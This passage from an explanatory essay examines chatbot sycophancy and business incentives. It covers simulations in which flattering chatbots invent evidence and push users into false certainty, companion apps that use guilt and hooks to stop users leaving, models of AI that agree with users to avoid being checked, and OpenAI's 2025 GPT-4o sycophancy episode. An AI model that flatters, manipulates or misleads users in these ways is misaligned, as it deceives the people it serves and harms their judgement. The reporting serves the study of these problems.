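The study measured how models behave when they give advice, not whether users trust the advice or return for more. It does suggest that awe and flattery could move in opposite directions, since awe should fade as people get used to a chatbot, while the chatbot may agree with them more as it accumulates their history. The GPT 5.1 result shows that this increase in agreement is not inevitable.

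### A simulation of false certainty

Some people have come to believe outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, cites an analysis of chat logs in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This correlation may not be causal, since people with strong delusions may both talk longer and give a chatbot more to endorse.

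Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation, led from MIT, to ask whether flattery alone could produce such certainty. A simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim that is in fact true, such as that vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
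2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot picks one piece at random and reports it accurately. A flattering one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes evidence up if necessary.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

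Each report multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. One report supporting the falsehood raises the user's confidence in it from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more reports for the falsehood than against it, the odds are about 130 to 1 and she is more than 99% sure. As her confidence grows, she states the falsehood more often, so a flattering chatbot confirms it more often, which raises her confidence further.

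The researchers ran 10,000 100-round conversations for each level of flattery. When the chatbot flattered in every round, half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. When it flattered in only 10% of rounds, the risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up evidence at random misled fewer users than a flattering one, so made-up evidence alone did not account for the harm.

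Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. A chatbot limited to true evidence misled fewer users, but still misled some by choosing which truths to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them were much safer, though not completely safe. Occasional flattery put them at greater risk than constant flattery, which they soon detected. Even with both remedies, flattery raised the risk of being misled.

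The remaining risk to informed users must be small. By a general result in probability, someone who starts out 50% sure and correctly allows for every possible level of flattery has, averaged over those levels, at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very small increase could harm many people when a product has a billion users.

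A simulation like this can show that flattery is enough to produce false certainty under stated assumptions, but it can't show how often that happens to real people. The simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot. Real people can also ask a friend or look things up, but they reason less well than she does. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery.

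The simulated user feels no awe or pleasure at praise and weighs every report with perfect care. Flattery can therefore mislead a user without making them careless. If this also happens outside the simulation, an experiment that measured only how attentively people read would miss part of the harm.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some apps use a more direct method to keep people talking. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support, and many users say goodbye to the chatbots as they would to a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three chat datasets. An app can detect a goodbye and respond before the user leaves.

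De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations with six apps and end each one by saying goodbye. In the five apps built mainly for companionship or entertainment, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rates ranged from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so companies that make companion chatbots can choose to avoid the practice.

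The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange that ended with one of these replies, though the neutral one was worded differently. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using the app.

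| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

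All five kinds of pressure prolonged the conversation. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and it did not significantly increase people's wish to leave the app. Pleading and pretending to hold the user back also drew some extra messages from users, but made them much keener to leave. A company that measured only engagement would count them all as successes and might not notice the likely effect on churn until later.

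Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had something left to say, and anger helped explain how many messages they sent after each of the five kinds of pressure. Differences in enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the prolonged conversations and found that people repeated their wish to leave in about three quarters of them. Many people were also polite to the chatbot while they tried to leave.

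The hint works by withholding information, which fits the finding by Noordewier and Gocłowska that curiosity is associated with knowing too little. This curiosity has little in common with the wonder that may follow awe, since the chatbot has done nothing astonishing. De Freitas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,160 people and found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to depend on a close relationship.

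These effects are large, but they cover a short period. The hint kept people chatting about 80 seconds longer, and they spent some of that time asking what the hint was about. The people who rated their wish to leave had not used the app. Nobody checked whether those who stayed to chat would have returned the next day.

### How the evidence compares with that on awe

Researchers have randomly assigned people to receive flattery in conversations with a chatbot, the setting that matters most. The main experiments on awe and persuasion used scenery instead, and Tully and colleagues' one attempt to make AI seem more magical may not have evoked any awe.

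The results on flattery are also more precise. In the live chats, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on people's sense of being in the right ran from 0.81 to 1.26 points, far from zero. The main results on awe and persuasion were barely significant. Cheng and colleagues found their effects in three experiments of about 800 people each, but all three came from one team and none had a neutral comparison.

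The experiments on flattery did not measure whether anyone felt awe, so their results don't show whether awe makes users more careful, less careful or neither.

The evidence that flattery retains customers is not much better than the evidence that awe does. People say they would return to a flattering chatbot, and a small majority choose it over the alternatives, but these experiments did not track whether customers of a real product stayed. Even the three-week study in *LLMs as Oracles* was shorter than one monthly billing period.

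## What subscriptions and advertising reward in theory

Nobody has shown that awe or flattery retains paying customers, but we can work out how much a company would gain if either did. That gain depends on how the company earns its money.

### What one user is worth

Suppose a subscriber pays a price p each month and sends m messages, and each message costs the company c to answer. The monthly profit is p − cm. If a fraction d of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/d months, which is 20 months at 5% churn. Over that time:

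value of a subscriber = (p − cm) / d

If the company instead shows an average of a ads per message and earns r from each ad:

value of an ad-funded user = (ar − c)m / d

The numbers in this example are invented. A subscription costs $20 a month and each answer costs the company 1 cent, with 300 messages a month and 5% churn. The ad-funded company shows one ad every five messages (a = 0.2) and earns 6 cents from each ad, so it takes in 1.2 cents per message and keeps 0.2 cents after costs. The last column of the table adds a company that charges users 2 cents a message.

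| | Flat subscription | Advertising | Charge per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | $17 | $0.60 | $3 |
| Value of one user | $340 | $12 | $60 |
| Effect of 30 more messages a month | −$6 | +$1.20 | +$6 |
| Effect of cutting churn to 4% | +$85 | +$3 | +$15 |

Only the subscription company loses money when people talk to its chatbot more. All three companies gain from lower churn, which makes each user worth 25% more to each of them. Advertising therefore rewards volume as well as retention.

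The gap between $340 and $12 depends entirely on the invented prices. If each ad earned 33 cents, the two users would be worth about the same. If each answer cost more than 1.2 cents, the ad-funded company would lose money on every message and want fewer of them too.

Messages and churn may also affect each other. If 30 extra messages a month strengthened a subscriber's habit enough to lower churn from 5% to 4.91%, the added revenue would cover the cost of the messages. A subscription company may therefore also encourage long conversations.

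When a user said goodbye, the companion apps that hinted there was more to say drew about 3.4 extra messages. If this worked on 20 goodbyes a month, it would raise the value of the ad-funded user from $12 to about $14.70, and the company would gain overall unless the tactic pushed churn above 6.1%. A subscription company would spend about $13.50 per user answering the same messages and would earn no extra revenue unless people stayed subscribed longer.

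### Free plans, caps and charges by use

A free plan without ads earns money only when somebody upgrades. If a free user has a chance u of upgrading each month, and a subscriber is worth V:

value of a free user = (uV − cm) / (u + d)

Say free users send 100 messages a month, 10% of them leave each month and 1% upgrade to the $340 subscription. Each free user is then worth about $22. Doubling the upgrade rate raises that to $48, but the free plan loses money if the rate falls below 0.3%. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes the problem of expensive queries and few upgrades, and found that people preferred a plan with ads as a compromise between a free plan and a full subscription.

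Most paid plans aren't unlimited. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) found that 16 of 29 sampled products built around AI sold a subscription with a usage quota. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) compares such plans to insurance because the company collects a fixed fee without knowing how much each customer will cost. In the paper's invented example, a customer who sends 3,000 messages a month costs $30 to serve, and the company loses $10. With a cap of 1,000 messages, it makes $10 instead. In May 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code stopped working for subscribers who had used up their weekly allowance, while ChatGPT moved subscribers who reached their limit to a less capable model.

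A subscriber who keeps reaching a usage cap is a good prospect for a more expensive plan, so a company that sets caps has a reason to encourage heavy use up to the cap. This weakens the idea that subscription companies want people to use their products less.

Charging by use rewards volume much as advertising does, but the customer pays for it. That should limit pointless conversation, though customers can't always see what they are paying for. Many language models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and some companies charge for it. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng, 2026) uses a formal model and measurements on coding problems to show that metered prices can encourage too much of this reasoning and fixed prices too little. Which pricing is better depends on whether the extra reasoning is worth more than it costs.

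### Where awe would earn money

Awe probably adds little to the number of messages people send over a year, because it should fade as they get used to the chatbot. For the same reason, it may not lower churn for long. If awe halved a new subscriber's churn for only the first two months, the subscriber's value would rise by about $17, compared with $340 if the effect were permanent.

An extra sign-up is worth more. A typical new subscriber brings in $340, and even one who leaves after a single month brings in $17. If an amazed customer buys a year in advance at the same price, the company collects $240 regardless of how they feel a few months later. Awe can also raise the upgrade rate, as when a free user gets a glimpse of a video generator and pays to keep using it.

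An ad-funded company earns only 60 cents from someone who stays for a month, so it would need about 28 amazed newcomers to match one such subscriber. It may well get them, because trying a free product costs nothing. Awe could also increase revenue per ad if it made users trust a chatbot's recommendations more, but no experiment has shown that awe at AI lowers scrutiny.

Flattery differs commercially from awe because a chatbot can praise someone in every conversation without surpassing its earlier feats. It could therefore affect both churn and volume for as long as the user enjoys it.

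### Do subscriptions keep products useful?

A 2025 commentary in The Japan Times argued that companies designed their chatbots to be as useful as possible because many Americans paid about $20 a month for one, and that advertising would bring back the attention economy of the web. The economics of a flat fee support part of this argument, since solving a problem in one message is more profitable than solving it in ten. Subscribers also see a charge every month, which gives them a regular occasion to consider whether the product is worth it.

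However, subscribers can only judge the quality they perceive. Suppose one update makes a chatbot more accurate and another only makes it sound more authoritative. If each cuts churn to 4%, each adds $85 per subscriber, and the company has a financial reason to choose the cheaper one. The woman with her great-grandfather's letter might renew because of the regimental history without learning that the chatbot invented it.

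Flat fees also reward companies for keeping subscribers who never open the app but don't get round to cancelling. Such a subscriber costs nothing to serve and is worth $400, more than an active one.

In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security), the security writer Bruce Schneier observes that all the leading chatbots are sycophantic and blames the companies' pursuit of profit. Several of those chatbots relied on subscriptions, so a monthly fee evidently doesn't prevent flattery, though this doesn't show that the fee caused it.

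### Search engines and ad-funded media

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page predicted in 1998 that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The prediction appears in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google, which later became one of the world's largest advertising businesses.

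One of Brin and Page's examples was a search for "cellular phone". Google's prototype ranked a study of how phones distract drivers near the top, and they thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that to its advertisers. In their other example, a major search engine did not return an airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to its name, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary.

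In the first example, advertising gives the company a reason to hide an unwelcome answer, and in the second, a reason to leave a gap that an ad can fill. Neither reason depends on keeping people on the site, so a chatbot company could have both even if its users never sent an extra message.

Economists who study ad-funded media often treat the attention people give to ads as a price. A broadcaster that adds commercials earns more per viewer but loses some viewers. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) reviews this literature and cites a 2005 paper by Anderson and Coate as showing that the market can produce either too many ads or too few, depending on the programmes and the competition.

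People seem to mind ads surprisingly little. For *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. For some users, the extension cut the number of ads they saw by 82%, but they spent only 6% more time on Facebook. The effect on engagement was still small after nineteen weeks. For others, it replaced their targeted ads with ads meant for someone else, and in the long run they spent 13% less time on Facebook.

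If chatbot users are equally tolerant, companies will be tempted to show many ads. In the invented example, going from two ads per ten messages to three would raise the value of a user from $12 to $48.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also simulated a Facebook that charged a fee instead of showing ads. Advertising was about as profitable and left users better off, because people are far more sensitive to paying money than to seeing ads. This is a serious argument for ad-funded chatbots, especially for people who can't afford $20 a month. But the simulation held content quality constant, so it excludes the harm that Brin and Page feared.

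Acemoglu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in a model with two kinds of user. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes a product look right for them when it isn't, while naive users underestimate this. The platform earns most by showing naive users many ads, which lead them to buy too much. Their extra demand lets the seller raise its price, so sophisticated buyers are worse off too.

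The two papers differ mainly on whether people's choices are good evidence of their interests. Someone who barely reacts to ads may find them harmless, or may not notice their effects. If awe led users to overestimate a chatbot's reliability, they would resemble the naive users in this model, and advertising would be more profitable and more harmful.

### Chatbots with both ads and subscriptions

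Two formal models from 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to chatbots. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides whether to include an ad in each answer to a non-subscriber. An ad earns money immediately, but leaving it out gives the user a better experience, which makes them more likely to return and eventually subscribe. The company should show an ad only when the immediate revenue exceeds the future value it puts at risk.

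Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers slowly. One that never showed ads kept the most users but gave up the most early revenue. The most profitable policy mixed the two. The simulated users leave because the model assumes ads drive people away, though the Facebook experiment suggests this effect may be weak. The main version of the model also assumes that subscribers never cancel, so it overstates the value of each conversion.

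*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly that designs a menu of plans for customers who differ in how much they value quality. Higher quality costs more to provide but makes ads more lucrative, for example because a more capable chatbot can match them to the conversation. Ads make the service less useful. The company chooses the quality, number of ads and price of every plan together.

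One of their numerical examples shows who wins and loses compared with a company that sells only subscriptions. Ranking customers by how much they value quality, their formulas give:

| Customers | With subscriptions only | With ads and subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No useful service |
| 25% to 50% | No useful service | Useful service with the most ads; better off |
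| 50% to 67% | Ad-free service | Higher quality before the effect of ads; better off |
| 67% to 85% | Ad-free service | Lower quality and some ads; worse off |
| Top 15% | Ad-free service | The same service at a higher price; worse off |

Premium customers can always switch to a cheaper plan, but ads make that plan less tempting. The company can therefore charge more for the premium plan, about 5% more for the keenest customer in this example.

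Limiting ads can help customers, but banning them may not be the best policy. In another example, total consumer surplus (the benefit customers get beyond what they pay) is 0.032 without a limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. With different inputs, even a slight limit hurts customers overall, because some lose a service that only ads made profitable.

Customers in this model know exactly how good each plan is. Awe and flattery matter because they may distort customers' judgement of a plan's quality, so the model can't show whether ads or subscriptions give a company more reason to exploit them.

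### Flattery as a way to avoid being checked

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) allow for users who don't know how good a chatbot is. They note existing explanations for sycophancy, including that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, which could make a chatbot flatter people without any executive wanting it to. Their model adds another explanation, in which the company gets no reward for agreement.

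In the model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is at what it does best. Cheng and Reshidi's examples include proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is little evidence of how well the AI will answer a question about tax. The AI may be less reliable on a user's topic, and the company wants to hide this because she will leave if she finds out.

If a user is equally likely to check any answer, the company does better to have the AI exaggerate the difference between its estimate and hers than to have it agree with her. A reliable source has strong evidence, so its answers depart further from what she already believes. Answers close to her view would therefore make the AI look less reliable. Suppose she thinks a house is worth $300,000 and the AI's honest estimate is $310,000. With the numbers in one of the paper's examples, the company's best answer is about $318,000 if she never checks,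 $312,000 if she checks a quarter of answers and $310,600 if she checks them all.

People may instead check mainly the answers that surprise them. They are then less likely to check an answer close to what they already think, so the company may gain by moving answers towards their opinions. In the same example, if the chance of a check starts at zero for unsurprising answers and rises towards a quarter for surprising ones, the best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the AI's estimates.

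This suggests that awe and flattery could reinforce each other. In the model, sycophancy becomes more widespread as advertised reliability rises, because each check then reveals a larger gap between advertised and actual reliability. A company whose AI amazes people with a mathematical proof could therefore gain more by having it agree with them about their taxes. The incentive would exist under both subscriptions and advertising, since both depend on keeping users.

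The argument works only if the company sets its policy in advance and the user knows the policy, though she can't tell whether a given answer comes from an AI as reliable as advertised. Real users know much less about how companies train their AI models. The theoretical model also leaves out emotion, so awe matters in it only if impressive feats raise the standard that people expect.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a simpler mechanism. People are less likely to use a chatbot the more it mismatches their values, but flattery makes the mismatch seem smaller. If an obvious mismatch would reduce the chance of use to 14%, hiding nine tenths of the penalty would keep it at 82%. These figures follow directly from the formula, so they illustrate the worry but aren't evidence for it.

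### Competition, reputation and advertisers

A company that misleads its users may lose them to a rival. In Zhang and colleagues' model, stronger competition leads a company to show fewer ads, though this result also assumes that competition makes ad-free answers relatively more valuable in the long run. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues more generally that a user can get the benefits of a trustworthy AI from several untrustworthy ones, provided their biases differ. The paper describes its analysis as highly stylised. The argument would be less reassuring if every company's chatbot flattered people in the same way.

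In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, competition also fails to solve the problem. Naive users overvalue ads, so they don't leave for a platform with fewer of them. Similarly, users who mistake flattery for good advice might choose the most flattering chatbot.

There is some evidence against such a race. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, but sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024. In their experiment, 1,500 people consulted chatbots about decisions such as how to invest money. Participants rated a more sycophantic version slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was marginally significant.

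These results suggest that companies may already supply about as much flattery as people want. They don't show that people want none, and people may want less reassurance about an investment than about a quarrel with a sister. Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels and found that people preferred the flattering chatbot, but the alternative was a chatbot that condemned the user.

Concern for a company's reputation can also limit how much its AI flatters users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found that many users who noticed flattery thought companies were using it deliberately to keep them engaged. Some stopped discussing their feelings with AI and used it only for practical tasks. This reaction would hurt an ad-funded company more than a subscription company. If a user cut back from 300 messages a month to 200 but didn't leave, their value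 would fall from $12 to $8 with ads and rise from $340 to $360 with a subscription.

Subscription companies lose money when subscribers cancel. If flattery lowers ordinary monthly churn from 5% to 4%, but another 2% of subscribers leave each month because they catch the chatbot in a serious mistake, total churn rises to 6% and a subscriber is worth $57 less than before. But this loss occurs only when people discover the mistakes. A programmer quickly notices when code doesn't run, whereas a family could keep a false regimental history in an album for decades without noticing the error.

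Advertisers also need trust, because people won't act on a recommendation they don't believe. Brin and Page described how OpenText reportedly sold top places in its search results, caused an uproar and did not survive as a search engine. But they expected the market to tolerate subtler bias, such as a small boost for friendly companies, because even experts would struggle to detect it.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) raises the same concern about chatbots. A label tells users which box is an ad, but they can't check whether the company has adjusted the answer above it. It also expresses doubt that advertisers will be content with a labelled box when a chatbot's main attraction is its personal conversation. Advertisers have a reason to protect a chatbot's reputation for neutrality, but a biased answer that looks neutral would serve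 them better than a neutral one until somebody exposed the bias.

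## How ChatGPT became more flattering before it carried ads

A chatbot can become more flattering even when its maker has no advertisers. In April 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads, OpenAI released an update that made it praise users so lavishly that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' preferences and released it largely because users liked it.

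### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

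OpenAI gave its first explanation that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May it published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

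An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the woman with her great-grandfather's letter guesses, wrongly, that his regiment fought at Verdun. A correction scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while agreement scores 6 and 9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total, the correction scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If it makes up 40%, agreement scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

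The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare them with other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

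According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. Still, if the employees are right, the company knew more about the risk than its account implies.

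ChatGPT was still flattering after the withdrawal. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

### How training on ratings produces agreement

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's preferences has three steps:

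1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second AI model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict those choices and gives any new answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that score highly.

None of these steps requires anyone to want a flattering chatbot. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

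In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. To look for a cause, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Other things equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choice. They also preferred truthful answers, so their ratings rewarded agreement and truthfulness.

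Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the model still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

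A small preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for the three-step procedure.) In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, their equations reduce to:

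new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^β

Here β measures how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. Suppose that before training, a chatbot agrees with a certain mistake 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The chatbot agrees 39% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% of the time with β = 5. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, training with β = 5 would cut agreement to about 5%.

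Training on ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, and experiments have found both. For each of many factual questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Sharma and colleagues found that only some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before that stage began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

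The most recent study, Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also finds only a modest preference for agreement. It used an AI grader to compare the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected in three collections of ratings.

| Who rated the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
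| Crowdworkers for Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because it is often strongest when the user is right. The most relevant exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers to their own questions. When a user there made an unfounded moral or personal claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. Among the Community Alignment annotators, it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may come partly from who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

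Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this bias, because the person rating an answer also asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent people, since users who share a misconception will tend to reward answers that repeat it. Users also rate an answer before they have had much chance to discover a mistake.

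Some companies now replace human raters with AI judges, but this may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges that played down those values. The effect was small even though the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause it.

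### Return visits as a measure of success

In its accounts of the April update, OpenAI says that users liked it but gives no figures for how often they came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by then. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates for the update to a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it.

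This test is the closest thing to a field experiment on whether flattery brings people back to a real product. In the laboratory studies of flattery, people only said whether they would return, whereas OpenAI recorded whether users did. The size of the effect and the length of the test are not public. HH also included changes to memory and fresher information, so some of its users may have returned because it was more useful.

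*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which found a similar pattern in GPT-4o's earlier training. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Someone who worked on the model described the effect on the number of daily users as "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on this method despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe. But daily user counts also reflect a company's other launches, such as the image generator that drew many users to ChatGPT in March 2025. The A/B tests of HH are better evidence because they compared two groups of users over the same period.

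OpenAI told the Times that it aimed for "healthy engagement", and that it watches whether people return because this shows ChatGPT is useful. It had said much the same in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), where it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned "daily, weekly, or monthly", and hoped that those it helped would "subscribe for the long haul".

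These aims are sensible for a company that charges a flat fee, because it gains from loyal subscribers but not from extra messages. But people may return to a chatbot because it solves their problems or because it makes them feel brilliant, and the company can't tell which from return visits. HH brought users back more often, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI already had some reason to worry about heavy use. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already lonely or distressed may also use it more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and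 poorly designed. The company did not act on the idea for months, then announced break reminders in its August statement.

Growth remained a priority after that statement. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to the Journal report that Low reproduces. For example, he said, OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming too agreeable.

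### What happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Many users were distressed, calling GPT-5 cold and saying that they had lost a friend. Their reaction suggests that they had not been returning mainly for usefulness, since GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

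*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One creative business owner said losing this "partner" without notice was a huge blow. Others were angry that OpenAI had taken away a choice they had paid for, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

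The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they can't show what typical users thought. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate their grief for a public audience. Posts that described a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights, but this correlation doesn't show that the loss of choice caused the protest.

The switch was also a poor test of warmth alone, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) includes a Reddit user's complaint that GPT-5 invented things twice in one session and pretended to have read a story. A commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) concludes that people were protesting how OpenAI had made the decision as well as expressing a preference for an older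 model.

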